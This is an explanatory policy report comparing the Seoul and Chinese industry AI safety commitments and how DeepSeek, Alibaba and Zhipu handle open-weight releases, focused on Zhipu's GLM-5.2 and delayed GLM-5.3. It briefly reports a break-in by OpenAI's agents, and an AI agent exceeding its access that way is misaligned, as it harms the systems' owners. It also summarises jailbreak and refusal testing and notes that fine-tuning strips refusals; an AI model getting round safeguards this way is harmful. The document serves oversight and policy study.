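# DeepSeek, Alibaba Qwen and Zhipu: AI Safety Commitments, Chinese State Oversight and Open-Weight Releases

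## Three developers, open weights and two sources of restraint

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are Chinese companies that build large language models, which write text and computer code in response to instructions. All three publish models that anyone can download, some of which are among the strongest available for download. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 (the Seoul commitments). In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (the AIIA commitments). The Chinese state also regulates AI services at home and had drafted new export rules by late 2026. It is unclear whether the state's rules restrain what these firms publish in the way that an agreement between the firms could.

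### The three firms

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as a side project of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund he had co-founded, building on the fund's AI research unit. He still holds 67.4% of DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), which put the company's implied value at US$86 billion. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion, about $150 million of it from a government-backed AI fund, as Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reported. Only the state fund invested directly and kept its voting rights; the other outside investors had to go through a partnership that Liang manages and got no votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The Standard's *DeepSeek's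 Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* listed two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the shareholders after a later round. DeepSeek sells online access to its models at prices far below American ones, and some investors have pressed it to find more ways to charge. Its main models are V3 (December 2024), the reasoning model R1 (January 2025) and V4 (April 2026). V3 first came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. R1 came under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the work.

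Alibaba is a publicly traded e-commerce group whose cloud computing subsidiary develops the Qwen models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba as marketing Qwen to companies and governments as a layer of software that runs on its cloud, so that a widely used free model brings in paying customers. Qwen models range from ones small enough for a phone to Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion weights and was published in February 2026. Since Qwen3 (April 2025), the usual licence has been Apache 2.0, which is as permissive as MIT for most purposes and also grants patent rights. However, Alibaba launched its top model, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 as an online service only and promised smaller versions of the series later, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

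Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing with money from Alibaba, Tencent and state bodies. It was the first developer of large language models to list in Hong Kong, and because it must publish accounts, its income is the easiest of the three to follow. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was 953.9 million yuan, five times the figure of a year earlier, but research and development alone cost 2.1 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reported that about 86.5% of the revenue came from customers who pay to use models on Zhipu's own online platform, a business that had overtaken installations on clients' premises. Zhipu released GLM-4.5, part of its GLM series, under the MIT licence in July 2025, and GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 followed in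 the summer of 2026. Zhipu thus earns most of its money from online access to a model line whose weights it also gives away, so any hosting company may compete with it by running the same files.

### What a download hands over

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output for a given input. An open-weight release publishes those numbers as files. Developers seldom release the training data or the full training code with them, so "open-weight" is a more exact term than "open source".

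Anyone with the files can run the model on their own machines, without an account or the developer's knowledge. They can also train it further on examples they choose (fine-tuning), which changes the weights, and publish the altered copy. Hardware sets a practical limit. A model with about one billion weights runs on a phone, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, while one with hundreds of billions needs powerful computers. People without such computers can rent them or buy access from a company that hosts the model.

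Suppose someone asks an online service for help breaking into a hospital's network. The request goes to the developer's computers, where one filter can stop it before it reaches the model and another can check the reply. The developer can also keep a log, notice a pattern over several weeks and close the account. These safeguards are software and staff around the model, and they aren't included in the files that people download.

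Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and these refusals remain after download because they are part of the weights. But anyone able to train the model further can remove them, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls such guardrails trivial to remove from open-weight models. Developers can also weaken a dangerous ability before they release a model. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. That reduction is also part of the weights, so further training can work against it.

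Developers also cannot take back open weights once they have released them. Transformer points out that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 still circulates, although its hosts took it down after researchers discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, writes in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that withdrawing a language model would have no practical effect because copies would remain online. Restraint therefore depends almost entirely on the release decision, when the developer chooses whether to publish the weights, offer the model only as an online service, delay it or withhold it.

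### How widely people use Chinese open models

Most figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish open models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of language-model downloads there between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models for 36.5%, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin'in açık kaynaklı yapay zekâ stratejisi meyve verdi* (2026). Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million of American ones. Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. They were also the base for 69% of the new fine-tuned and adapted models that appeared in February 2026.

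Later counts are higher but inconsistent. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, citing Hugging Face, and over 300,000 derivative models, citing the Qwen team. In December, ifeng's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reported just over 170,000 derivatives, citing Hugging Face's autumn report. The upward trend is not in dispute, but the exact totals deserve little trust. Lambert and Brand explain that any request for a model's files counts as a download, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds to the count, while a company that downloads once and serves thousands of staff adds one.

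Download totals are also a poor guide to danger, because most downloads are of small models, while the models most likely to help with severe harm have over 100 billion parameters. Among models of known size, those with under one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and those with over 100 billion for only 1%, according to Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026).

Records of actual use are more relevant. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many models, handled 210 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in the week to 22 November 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion tokens and three American models for 19 trillion. DeepSeek models held the first two places and a Zhipu model the third. Yicai Global adds that the data exclude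 developers' own platforms, other clouds and private installations, so they don't measure shares of the world market. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among research papers that used a single family of models, Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use and Qwen alone for nearly half.

How far these models trail the best closed ones matters as much as how many people use them. On a composite ranking in Hugging Face's autumn report, closed models now lead open ones with similar scores by two to five months, according to ifeng. Zhipu claims that its GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5, from the American developer Anthropic, on some tests of finding flaws in source code, though it did worse at the harder task of exploiting them. Anthropic had restricted its original Mythos model to selected American organisations because of its cyberattack capabilities, as Shen (2026) recounts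 in the *South China Morning Post*. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 openly, so if its claim holds, anyone with enough hardware can now use part of an ability that Anthropic had reserved for approved customers.

### A promise or an order

A developer that holds back a strong model while its rivals release theirs loses users to them, and the rivals' weights spread anyway. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's most vocal advocates of closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to the success of open competitors.

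One way firms can respond to that pressure is to make a promise together. Each accepts a limit because the others do too, so none loses ground by keeping to it. The promise binds only the firms that sign it, and it lasts only while they believe the others are keeping their word. A state order or licence requirement does not depend on that trust, because it carries penalties and can bind every developer in the country at once. But officials choose its purpose, which may be to control political content or keep technology out of foreign hands rather than to prevent a biological attack.

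Chinese officials have so far supported open models while also discussing restrictions. Government plans have favoured open-source development since 2017. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping urged his audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 to encourage it, and warned about AI's advance in the same speech. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has also met leading developers, including Alibaba and Zhipu, to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. Webster, who analysed the Reuters report of those meetings, argues that the government already has the legal power to restrict open releases. He thinks its failure to use that power suggests that officials did not yet consider the danger great enough.

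A state rule can replace a pledge only if it does what the pledge is meant to do. The five tests of substitution are questions for determining whether a rule does this. A pledge can also fail these tests.

1. Does the rule cover severe harms such as cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control over an AI system? A ban on politically forbidden answers would fail here, however strictly officials enforced it.
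2. Does it apply when a developer publishes weights? A duty that begins when a chatbot opens to the Chinese public would miss a firm that only uploads files to Hugging Face.
3. Does it reach the strongest models and all domestic rivals? An order to Alibaba alone would leave DeepSeek free to publish a model of the same strength a month later.
4. Can an outsider check compliance? The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, according to Actualno, which leaves outsiders very little to check.
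5. Has it demonstrably changed a release? Alibaba's decision to keep its top model closed in the spring of 2026 would not count, since Webster attributes it to company strategy after seeing DeepSeek and others go on publishing theirs.

### Pledges and state measures, May 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Who acted | Pledge or measure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Zhipu, with AI companies from several other countries | Signs the Seoul commitments |
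| September 2024 | TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee | Publishes the first AI Safety Governance Framework |
| December 2024 | 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba | Sign the AIIA commitments |
| July 2025 | Chinese government | Releases the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which promotes open-source AI |
| September 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies | Rules on labelling AI-generated content take effect |
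| September 2025 | TC260 | Publishes version 2.0 of the framework |
| November 2025 | National standards authorities | Security standard for generative AI services takes effect |
| January 2026 | National legislature | Amended Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI, takes effect |
| Mid-2026 | MOFCOM | Discusses limits on foreign access to advanced models with developers |
| September 2026 | TC260 | Publishes version 3.0 of the framework |
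| October 2026 | MOFCOM | Draft changes to the catalogue of export-controlled technologies |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek | Publishes its own conditions for withholding weights |

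## Zhipu and the Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the same promises about severe risks from their most advanced models. Zhipu was the only Chinese organisation among them. The promises are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them and no outside body with the power to inspect. The full text is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies.

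### Eight commitments and a deadline

Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The framework was to show how the signatory carried out eight numbered commitments, grouped under three outcomes. Commitments I to V cover risk management, VI covers internal accountability, and VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders.

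| Commitment | What each signatory promises |
|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close each model comes to them |
| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds |
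| IV | Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot bring the risk below it |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out I to V |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out I to VI, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit |
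| VIII | Explain what part, if any, governments, academics and others play in assessing its models and its adherence to the framework |

Commitments II and IV matter most for a release decision. Under II, a company decides in advance how much risk is too much. For example, it might decide not to accept a model that enables an amateur to shut down a hospital's network, and then test how close each new model comes to doing so. The company has to explain how it set the threshold and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should also take advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate, which for Zhipu is the Chinese government. The drafters therefore expected states to have some say in companies' thresholds.

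Under commitment IV, a company whose model reaches the threshold may continue developing or deploying it only if the company judges that safeguards bring the remaining risk back below that level. Otherwise the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments don't list which severe risks the thresholds must cover. Two signatories could therefore both comply and still release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

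Signatories also committed to current good practice, including protecting unreleased weights, reporting publicly what a model can and cannot do, and red-teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They may change their approach as the science develops, but they promised to announce any changes and explain them.

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. A company whose models trail the leaders by a few months therefore has some room to argue that the commitments don't yet apply to it.

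### What "deploy" means when a developer publishes weights

The drafters did not define "deploy". A developer deploys a closed model by opening a service. For an open model, the more natural reading is that uploading the weights is itself a deployment. A developer could argue that it deploys an open model only when it runs a service, and that anyone who downloads the files deploys their own copy. But under that reading, the promise in commitment IV would require almost nothing of developers of open models. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the list of signatories, because Meta, Mistral AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute were all publishing weights when they signed.

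On that reading, the commitments require more of an open-weight developer than of a closed one. Commitment I requires companies to consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work. Because users can train refusals out of an open-weight model, a developer would have to measure the risk of the model without them to assess it honestly. The developer must also get this assessment right before release, since it cannot recall the weights.

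Many companies release a model in two steps, first as an online service and then as weights. Each step is a deployment with its own level of risk, so a test that shows the online service is safe enough to launch does not necessarily show that the weights are safe to release.

### Who signed

The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that the list of signatories grew on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. They brought the total to 20 companies, three of them Chinese.

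DeepSeek and Alibaba are on neither list. MLex gave no reason for their absence, and neither company is known to have explained it publicly. DeepSeek may be missing from the first list because it was little known in May 2024, but that doesn't explain its absence from the second, since it was famous by the time the governments added names. Alibaba was connected to the process through its investments in Zhipu and MiniMax. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, had hoped that the similarity between the Seoul commitments and the domestic Chinese pledge, which Zhipu also signed, would bring companies closer together in Paris.

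Of the three firms, only Zhipu agreed to the Seoul commitments. If commitment IV required Zhipu to withhold a model, Zhipu would have no assurance under the commitments that DeepSeek and Alibaba would also withhold a similar model.

### The missing framework

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a public list of which signatories have published a safety framework. A December 2025 copy of the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed none for Zhipu, ten months after the deadline.

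Twelve of the 20 signatories did: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, NAVER, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. IBM had summarised its existing practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The remaining six were Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute.

All three Chinese signatories had therefore missed the deadline, but so had a French company, an American one and an institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the four companies that joined in February 2025, Magic and Nvidia have frameworks, although METR had counted Nvidia among the missing in an earlier version of the list. The other two, 01.AI and MiniMax, had published nothing. Meta and Nvidia have both released open models and written frameworks, so a business built on open weights doesn't explain the gap.

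No Zhipu framework is known to have appeared since that copy of the list. However, the company has been listed in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026 and could have described its risk policy in a prospectus or annual report. Such a filing would count towards the Seoul commitment if it set thresholds and included Zhipu's planned response to reaching them, but not if it contained only the general warning about AI risks that companies routinely give investors.

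Like Zhipu, Cohere, NAVER and G42 did not lead the field, but they published frameworks. METR also offers a sample framework for companies that have yet to reach the frontier. This weakens the argument Zhipu could make that it had no frontier model in February 2025 and so had nothing to write a framework about. If Zhipu had decided that the duty didn't apply to it, it should have said so publicly, because it had promised to explain changes of approach.

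### GLM-5.2 and the frontier exemption

By the summer of 2026 this defence had become much weaker. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reports that Zhipu launched the model for paying subscribers on 13 June and published its weights under the MIT licence on 16 June. Zhipu therefore had only three days to learn from how customers used the model before anyone could download it. The release was well timed commercially. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the US government had restricted Anthropic's strongest models to American citizens one day earlier.

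The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, carried out the most detailed outside examination of GLM-5.2. Its staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own servers. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI also noted that Zhipu had reported no results of its own for cyberattack ability, resistance to hijacking by attackers, or refusal of dangerous requests.

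CAISI's own tests found the safeguards uneven. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw step by step, without openly malicious wording. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

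CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, but its report includes some favorable findings, such as that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. SaferAI, a European non-profit, found worse results on refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it. Differences in the tasks probably explain why CAISI saw some refusals and SaferAI saw none. Both tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals in place, so a user who trained them away would get even fewer refusals.

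It is debatable whether GLM-5.2 counted as frontier AI. CAISI found it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in general ability, and with a four-month-old Anthropic model in cyber ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a similar lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. But in two security companies' tests of investigating attacks and finding flaws, GLM-5.2 performed as well as leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The companies were Graphistry and Semgrep.

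Taken literally, the definition lets a company release the world's strongest open-weight model without any duty under the Seoul commitments, as long as some closed model is stronger. It compares models only by capability, regardless of whether the developer can still block misuse.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu handled its next model more cautiously. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards.

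The reason was the model's skill at hacking. Zhipu wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had set out to improve part of it by letting the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The bigger surprise was in exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Zhipu's figure on ExploitBench, a test of that skill, rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes the jump to training that rewarded the model for exploiting flaws, and says that Zhipu had not intended the jump.

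In their Reuters report on the launch, Baptista and Chen compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 using Zhipu's figures. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Mythos 5 was well ahead on ExploitBench, at 78.0%. No outsider had verified these figures at the time. If they are right, GLM-5.3 meets at least part of the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

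Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits every gain to further training. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so in principle anyone with enough computing power and skill could have trained them to the same hacking ability without Zhipu's knowledge. A risk assessment for an open-weight model would have to estimate what others could later turn it into. In this case, even Zhipu had failed to predict how much the model would improve in two more months.

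Among the safeguards, Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. Zhipu also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users and to give selected security partners access first. Of these measures, only the training is part of the weights. According to Axios, Zhipu acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people changed or used the model after publication.

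Zhipu published the weights at the end of August. Their model card lists the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores as the announcement, so either Zhipu left the model's hacking ability intact or it didn't measure it again after the two weeks of work. The card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which run on less powerful hardware.

The licence did change. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that companies that sell access to the model and have revenue above a certain level must undergo a security review by Zhipu. This gives Zhipu some influence over large, law-abiding hosts, but a criminal who runs the files privately can ignore it. The clause may also have a commercial purpose, since those hosts compete with Zhipu for paying customers. While the main model was still under review, Zhipu published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under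 the plain MIT licence, which has no such clause.

The delay may have done more good through the warnings Zhipu sent out. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that the company alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it opened the weights. Zhipu's public register listed 2,436 flaws, 1,097 of them rated high or critical, in 269 open-source projects. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, 53 of the flaws were public on 18 August and the other 2,383 were under embargo, which normally gives maintainers time to prepare a fix before attackers learn the details. More than half of the findings came from one security company, Clouditera, and university laboratories contributed hundreds more, so the register isn't a measure of GLM-5.3 alone.

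Each repair removes a target for everyone, including people who have removed the model's refusals, so the repairs still help after the weights are released. But two weeks is a short time to repair more than two thousand flaws, and nobody has reported how many the maintainers had fixed by the end of August.

### Whether the review kept a Seoul promise

Some of Zhipu's actions match the commitments. It assessed the model before publishing the weights, as commitment I requires, and involved outside security partners. It also reported the model's cyber scores, including those that make it look dangerous, which fits the promise to disclose capabilities. This was an improvement on its handling of GLM-5.2. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds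 before.

Zhipu has not met the central duties, as far as the public record shows. It has not named a threshold, as commitment II requires, so no one, including Zhipu, can show that GLM-5.3 met it. Commitment IV requires a procedure, written in advance, that could end in a refusal to publish. Zhipu announced the release date together with the review, which suggests that it expected to publish whatever the testers found. It has not released the results. Commitment VII allows a company to withhold dangerous details, but that exception hardly covers what the testers tried and what standard the model had to meet. None of the published accounts mentions a test of the model with its refusals removed.

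This doesn't mean Zhipu should have withheld GLM-5.3. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after the announcement that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but OpenAI sells a competing closed product. Evidence from Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is more reassuring, though it may not apply to GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, American and British government testers found in July that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models achieved it on about 20 with their safeguards off. On Zhipu's version of the test, however, GLM-5.3 scores much higher than Kimi K3, at 54.4% against 32.2%.

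Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents after guardrails prevented American models from helping. Zhipu argues that defenders with small budgets need tools like this. A framework would have required Zhipu to state how much added risk it accepts in exchange for such benefits.

### Whether the pledge caused the delay

The timing makes it doubtful that the Seoul commitments prompted Zhipu's safety review of GLM-5.3. Zhipu had been bound by them for two years when it published GLM-5.2 within three days of launch, without any safety results. It delayed GLM-5.3 two months later under the same commitments. Something else must have changed in between, and the obvious candidate is GLM-5.3's unexpected hacking ability.

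Zhipu also had an example to follow in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for limited access to Mythos. Baptista and Chen note that Zhipu's announcement echoed the scheme's language. Wagner described Zhipu's plan as a Chinese version of Glasswing that treats openness as an advantage. None of the accounts by Axios, Reuters, Bloomberg or DeepLearning.AI connects the delay with the Seoul commitments.

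Ding and Anderson place the August decision among several moves by Chinese developers that followed government signals about the risks of AI. The clearest of those signals, the draft export ban on AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, came in October, too late to explain the decision. Earlier contacts, such as Zhipu's talks with MOFCOM in mid-2026, could have contributed, but nobody has shown that they did.

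Moonshot and Tencent never signed the Seoul commitments, yet both reduced the offensive cyber abilities of models they released in the autumn of 2026. This further weakens the case that the commitments influenced Zhipu. The two companies' changes went further than Zhipu's in one respect, because they weakened the ability itself. The commitments may still have influenced Zhipu in ways that are not publicly visible, for instance by giving its safety staff an argument to use with management. Showing this would take a document from before August 2026 in which Zhipu set a limit on cyber risk and tied its release decisions to it. Zhipu had promised to publish such a document by February 2025.

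## The Chinese industry commitments of December 2024

Of the three companies, only Zhipu made the Seoul promises, but seven months later all three signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) had launched. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), 17 Chinese companies endorsed the commitments on 24 December 2024. The AGORA database dates its English text, China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), to 1 December, perhaps because its editors knew only the month.

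The AIIA commitments, unlike the Seoul commitments, have the signatures of all three rivals, but they require much less of a company that is about to publish a model.

### The six commitments

The preamble describes the commitments as industry self-regulation and as a code of conduct for the signatories. Each company promises to do the following.

1. **Safety teams and risk management.** Name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team and manage risks throughout development and deployment. Define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects.
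2. **Model testing.** Have specialists red-team models before each release or update. For large models, give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. **Data protection.** Detect attempts to poison training data, encrypt operational data, restrict access to it and prevent models from revealing business secrets or private information.
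4. **Infrastructure security.** Monitor the hardware and software that run AI systems, look for weaknesses with simulated attacks and prepare an emergency response.
5. **Transparency.** Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable, what its limits are and what risks it may carry.
6. **Safety research.** Study the risks of new applications such as robots and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. These risks include bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". Share the findings publicly.

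Commitments III and IV mostly protect the company and its customers. They could make it harder to steal user data from Alibaba's cloud, but they don't affect what someone does with a downloaded copy of Qwen.

Two other clauses bear on the release decision. Commitment II requires red-teaming before a "release", a word that covers uploading weights more clearly than the Seoul term "deploy" does. Commitment I's clause on open-source projects is more direct in Chinese than in English. In the Chinese text, companies promise to take corresponding safety measures when they open-source something, so the duty applies at the moment of publication. The Chinese wording appears in CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a later version with the same first five commitments.

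Neither language version gives an example of a suitable measure. A company could rely on trained refusals or a licence term, although neither stops a determined attacker. It could also delay releasing the weights or withhold them, but the text doesn't require the company to consider either option.

The "baselines" in Commitment I are the closest equivalent to the thresholds in the Seoul commitments, but each company may choose what its baselines measure. A company could, for instance, require its chatbot to refuse 95% of a list of abusive prompts and never test whether the model can break into a network. The Chinese commitments also set no consequence for missing a baseline.

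### The signatories

The first 17 signatories included most of China's leading AI developers. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group and ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine were large technology companies or parts of them. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were younger companies that specialised in language models. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm had worked on AI for longer. The others were the security company Qihoo 360, the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

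DeepSeek is easy to miss in the English version, which lists it as "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research", apparently a literal translation of its Chinese name. The rest of the entry matches DeepSeek's legal name in a state standard translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Concordia AI also names DeepSeek as a signatory.

Five more companies had joined the commitments by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025): the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them competes with DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu to publish the strongest open model. The total was still 22 in January 2026.

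Moonshot AI competes with these companies but was not among the 22 signatories, so the commitments would not have bound it even if they had included a promise to hold back dangerous models. The list still covers far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul commitments do. It includes all three Chinese signatories of those commitments, along with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and Baidu.

### The ministry behind the alliance

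The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, drafted the commitments and published them through the AIIA, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The companies did not negotiate the text among themselves. CAICT also runs the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is the alliance's secretary-general.

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) argues that the ministry's backing makes the promises especially significant, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow government priorities. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, also cites a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when AIIA working groups under CAICT officials issued recommendations and wrote an industry pledge on self-discipline. The government later based its rules for recommendation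 algorithms and deepfakes on that work. If it did the same with the December commitments, they would become the basis for rules with penalties.

The tie to the ministry may also explain why the commitments are mild. Singer suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. Companies acting on their own concerns might have made stricter commitments, or none.

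CAICT could also help the companies trust one another. DeepSeek is unlikely to show Alibaba its test results, but both might show theirs to CAICT, which could then confirm that each had kept its commitments. The commitments don't give CAICT this role or the power to inspect a model, stop a release or punish a company.

### How close the text comes to Seoul

| | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
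|---|---|---|
| Severe-risk thresholds | Each company sets levels of severe risk that it would find intolerable | Each company sets "realistic" risk baselines, which need not concern severe risks |
| Promise not to deploy | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | None |
| Publication duty | A safety framework, and information on how the company carries it out | Safety measures, and each model's capabilities, limits and potential risks |
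| Deadline | The Paris summit of 10 February 2025 | None in the text |
| Outside checking | Companies explain what part outsiders play, but nobody has the power to inspect | General oversight by "all stakeholders", but nobody has the power to inspect |
| Open weights | No specific clause | Appropriate safety measures for open-source projects |

In January 2025 Singer said the two texts showed a "surprising consensus" between leading American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards. He noted that both include red-teaming, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal structures for managing risk. Some of the language is identical, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. That seems likely, since both also promise to use AI to help solve the world's or society's most pressing problems.

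But Singer overstates the similarity when he writes that both sets of signatories promised red-teaming "to identify severe threats". The AIIA testing clause doesn't mention severe threats. Its stated aim is to improve performance, safety and reliability, and its examples are everyday fields such as schools, hospitals and banks. Such a test would catch a model that gives a doctor the wrong dose, but might miss one that gives an attacker accurate instructions for breaking into the hospital's network.

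Singer acknowledges that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what happens when a model reaches one, while the Chinese text has more on data, infrastructure and open source. Concordia AI drew a similar distinction. This might be a difference of emphasis for most purposes, but it is decisive for a company deciding whether to publish weights. The two pledges converge on how a responsible company should organise itself, but not on when it should hold a model back.

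Singer nevertheless kept his view. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) still found that the Chinese text closely mirrored the Seoul one.

Alex Colville objects to Singer's claim on other grounds in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), calling it "imagined convergence". Ten of the first 17 signatories had contributed to new state standards on the security of generative AI. Violations of "core socialist values" top the standards' list of risks. Colville infers that the signatories understand the pledge's "safety" in much the same way, with political control first.

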